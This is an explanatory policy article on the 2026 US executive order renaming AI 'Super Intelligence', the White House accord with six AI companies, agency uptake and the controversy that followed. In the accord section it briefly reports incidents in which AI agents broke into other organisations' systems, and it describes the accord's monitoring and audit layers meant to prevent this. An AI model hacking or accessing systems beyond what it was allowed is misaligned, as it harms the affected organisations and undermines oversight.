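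The main criticism is that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails on the conditions that make deterrence work. Everyone would notice a nuclear attack and know that retaliation would be devastating. But a bid for superintelligence might look like any other large training run, and sabotage might only delay it. There might also be no single target worth attacking if a company spread its work over many sites or if the decisive advance were an algorithm.

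A hypothetical example shows how serious the first problem could be. Suppose one in 50 large training runs is a real attempt to build superintelligence, and a rival's intelligence service correctly identifies 90% of those attempts but also raises the alarm about 10% of ordinary runs. About 84% of its alarms would then be false. A government that attacked after every alarm would often start a conflict over an ordinary commercial product, but if it waited for certainty, it might act too late.

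Inspections could reduce false alarms, which is one reason Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend them. But the two governments would first have to agree on which projects count as a bid for superintelligence. That might be harder for them than for Congress, because each would want a definition that exempted its own companies.

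## The US government's renaming of AI as Super Intelligence

President Trump has renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", and since 29 September 2026 US federal agencies have had orders to use that term or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The new term covers everything the old one did, including spam filters. Researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability, and as far as anyone outside the AI companies knows, nobody has built one. When Trump made the change, some members of Congress were trying to define superintelligence so that they could ban it.

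### From a complaint to an executive order

At an AI summit in Washington in July 2025, Trump said that he didn't like anything "artificial" and that the name should change. On 19 September 2026 he asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence", according to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*. Three days later he announced a fourth option, "Super Intelligence", to the UN General Assembly. He said it "sounds much better", according to The Korea Times' *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super intelligence'*.

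On 23 September, the day Sanders introduced his bill to ban superintelligence, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios spoke to the UN Security Council about the administration's approach. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley on Mondaq, he argued that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. In 2023 OpenAI's founders had used the word "superintelligence" to argue for such a structure.

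The name entered diplomacy on 25 September, when the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Trump's summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The United States said both sides had agreed to the term. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement the next day referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The difference probably matters little to the talks, because the American government uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI.

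Four days later, Trump made the name official by signing an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). He signed it hours after a White House lunch at which nearly two dozen technology leaders discussed the risks of AI.

### What the order requires

The order requires executive departments and agencies to use the new terms in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting", but the order doesn't specify what that would involve. Arnold & Porter therefore advise companies to choose their words carefully in proposals and filings, and to consider keeping the old term when they cite an existing law or contract.

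The exceptions are wide:

- Statutes still use "artificial intelligence", because only Congress can change them.
- Agencies don't have to alter earlier regulations, presidential actions, contracts or grants. Trump's own order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), therefore keeps the old name.
- Private companies and individuals have no duties under the order, and there is no penalty for anyone who ignores it.

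In the first section, Trump argues that today's frontier systems do more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. He says they "amplify human ingenuity" and let Americans achieve things in science and medicine that used to be impossible, so the government's vocabulary should reflect their promise.

The order justifies the name "Super Intelligence" by what the best systems can do, but the definition in its third section isn't limited to frontier systems. It covers whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set. A program that predicts which bank payments are fraudulent would count. The federal definition comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which the legal database Counsel Stack dates to 1 January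 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT.

The order also gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to send Trump proposed legislation defining "Super Intelligence" in a way that reflects the abilities described in the order's first section. He had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the legal definition of AI. No report of a finished proposal seems to have appeared by early December, though the order doesn't require anyone to publish it.

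Turning that first section into law would be difficult, since even a spreadsheet arguably amplifies human ingenuity. If Congress instead limited the term to frontier systems, the fraud detector would stop being "Super Intelligence", and agencies would need another name for it because they aren't supposed to call it AI either. Many contracts, grants and reporting rules borrow the existing definition, so a narrower or broader one could change which products they cover. Wiley's lawyers think the proposal could include limits on state AI laws, which the order doesn't mention.

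### The White House accord

On the day he signed the order, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. This is probably the agreement that Alexandr Wang later called the "SI Accords".

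The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the one-page text. The companies commit themselves to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that ensure models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
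2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The clause about hacking responds to incidents that year in which agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. But none of the four layers requires a company to stop or delay anything, so a developer could keep every promise in the accord and still build a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method; the companies are to meet and work out standards among themselves. Earlier that month Amodei had wanted outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, but the third layer doesn't require that.

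The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is consistent with Amodei's view, because it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

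A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. If a listed company falsely told investors that it had an outside auditor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, might treat that as a material misrepresentation. Arnold & Porter also expect that the four layers could become a standard for companies that never signed, through supply contracts, insurance policies or court arguments about reasonable care. If so, the accord would change companies' behavior more than the order about the name does.

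### The Super Intelligence Force and "THE ENEMY"

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). *Трамп поручил сделать термин «сверхинтеллект» обязательным* (Vedomosti, 2026) describes its job as coordinating federal work to keep the American lead in AI. The Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, would create a department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

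Four days later Trump went well beyond his own order, writing on Truth Social that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" instead of the "highly accepted new and more accurate term" to be "THE ENEMY!" Taken literally, this included most of the companies that had just signed his accord. He didn't specify any consequences, and the order doesn't provide for any.

### One sentence with two meanings

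The White House claimed in its fact sheet on the order that the United States leads the world in Super Intelligence. 1news.az's *Белый дом* reproduces much of the fact sheet in Russian.

Under the order's definition, the claim means that Americans build and use the best AI. That is reasonable, and even people who want to slow AI development usually accept that American laboratories are ahead. In the researchers' sense, it means that American developers have already built a superintelligence, and a better one than anyone else's. There is no public evidence for that, and if the Sanders–Casar bill became law, making the claim in that sense would come close to admitting a violation.

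The new name could also make a ban on superintelligence sound broader than it is. Under the older meaning, the ban would leave today's assistants on sale, but someone who learned the word from a federal website could think it would outlaw spam filters and fraud detectors. An opponent of the bill could encourage that impression without saying anything false by the government's definition.

The two senses are hard to separate. When Musk said in November that "super intelligence" had achieved the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, he may have meant that machines had surpassed the best mathematicians, or only that somebody had used AI.

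Courts are unlikely to be confused, because the bill uses the term "artificial superintelligence" and defines it. Careful writers can do the same. Confusion is more likely in speech, where listeners can't hear the capital letters or the space in "Super Intelligence", and in translation. One short Vedomosti report translates the American label with two different Russian words and capitalises neither in its running text.

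Within a day of the UN speech, journalists pointed out that the new name already had another meaning. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, explained that Trump was rebranding AI with "an existing term of art", and Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) made the same point in its headline. People who warn about superintelligence have the most to lose from the change. They had already seen companies apply the word to diagnostic tools and homework helpers. Now the public will hear their warnings that nobody could control a superintelligence alongside official notices about the Super Intelligence in use at government agencies.

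### Who uses the new name?

Federal agencies have adopted the name "Super Intelligence" (SI), though not all at once. On signing day, the menu above the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) still listed "Lead the World in AI" and a link to AI.Gov. The fact sheet used the new name even for earlier policy, crediting Trump with revoking the Biden administration's measures on SI, but kept "AI" in the title of the 2025 action plan.

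The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary standards for AI, posted a notice that it was updating its communications "as directed". On 9 November the SEC held a roundtable on data "in the age of super intelligence", according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chairman Atkins Delivers Closing Remarks at Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data* (2026). A week later the Food and Drug Administration began using the terms in public communications and assured companies that they had no new obligations when submitting information. The Commerce Department used them in a notice of 27 November about an export programme. These examples show that agencies follow orders, but they are weak evidence that agency staff find the name useful.

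Few companies have adopted the new name. Meta uses it, but it had already named a laboratory for superintelligence in 2025. Musk uses it in his posts, and at a White House event he corrected himself from "AI" to "SI", according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). OpenAI's statement of 30 November, two months after the order, still uses "superintelligence" for something in the future that needs limits.

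The press has mostly resisted the name, often printing it in quotation marks. In late November Trump complained that Fox News and The Wall Street Journal, neither known for hostility to Republicans, "go out of their way to use artificial intelligence", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump says US market regulator to require 'super intelligence' term*. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* concluded that the term had "failed to find acceptance".

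China gave the clearest response of any foreign government, and it kept "AI" in its own statement. No foreign government seems to have adopted the American label by early December.

### Could the SEC make the name compulsory?

On 28 November, the day Kratsios's definition was due, Trump attacked the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream for repeatedly saying "artificial". He wrote that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, "will soon be making that term mandatory". He didn't say for whom, and the SEC had announced no such change when the press asked about it.

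The SEC regulates what listed companies tell investors, but it has no general power over how people speak. According to Bloomberg, it could define the term under one of its statutes and warn companies that similar terms might mislead investors. It could also issue guidance and have its staff question companies that don't comply. A binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking, including an analysis of what the change would cost companies. Any of these steps could prompt lawsuits under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech.

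A rule meant to prevent misleading language might mislead investors in this case. If a software company had to write that its product "uses Super Intelligence", an investor who knew the older meaning could reasonably read that as an extraordinary claim.

Much of the criticism came from the right. Brit Hume of Fox News defended Bream and argued that Americans should choose their own words. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former Republican congresswoman, wrote "Artificial Intelligence" five times in one post. Billy Binion, a reporter for Reason, compared Trump's demand to the progressive policing of language that conservatives complain about, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*. The same article quotes Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, as saying he would "immediately disregard" anyone who backed the phrase. If many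 people come to see the word as a sign of loyalty to Trump, they may also be less willing to listen to researchers who have used it for years.

Bream carried on saying "AI". She told viewers that whichever name people prefer, "the questions are still the same".

### Accuracy or marketing?

The administration argues that the old name undersells the technology. The White House said in its fact sheet that "artificial intelligence" implies mere imitation or automation of the human mind, and that the new name would keep agencies focused on using the technology to strengthen the economy and improve people's lives. Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'* quotes the White House's phrase "immense opportunity". Trump was blunter, telling reporters that "Artificial Intelligence is like fake news", according to Business Today.

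The objection to "artificial" has some merit, because the word can mean fake as well as man-made, and a system that helps to work on famous mathematical problems isn't fake. But the order's historical argument is doubtful. Trump writes that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when the name came into use. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues used it in a research proposal of August 1955, which conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. No system of 2026 has clearly achieved that. The new name is also inaccurate under the order's own definition, which is broad enough to include spam filters.

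Many observers think the renaming is meant to make AI more popular. Hindustan Times called it an attempt to fix a "branding problem" and cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter rules for AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. The Korea Times considered the dispute primarily political and pointed to Trump's fondness for renaming things. He had already ordered officials to call the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America and Lake Ontario Lake America.

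The best evidence for the marketing explanation is the poll of 19 September. "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" are all words of praise, and none is an established term for a kind of AI. Someone who wanted a more precise description would be unlikely to have started with them. Trump seems to have been looking for a superlative when he settled on a technical term that some researchers use for a machine they think could kill everyone.

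It isn't clear that the name has persuaded anybody. Nobody appears to have published a poll comparing reactions to "AI" and "Super Intelligence". Five weeks after the order, voters approved most of the local measures to restrict data centres, though mainly for reasons that a new name wouldn't affect.
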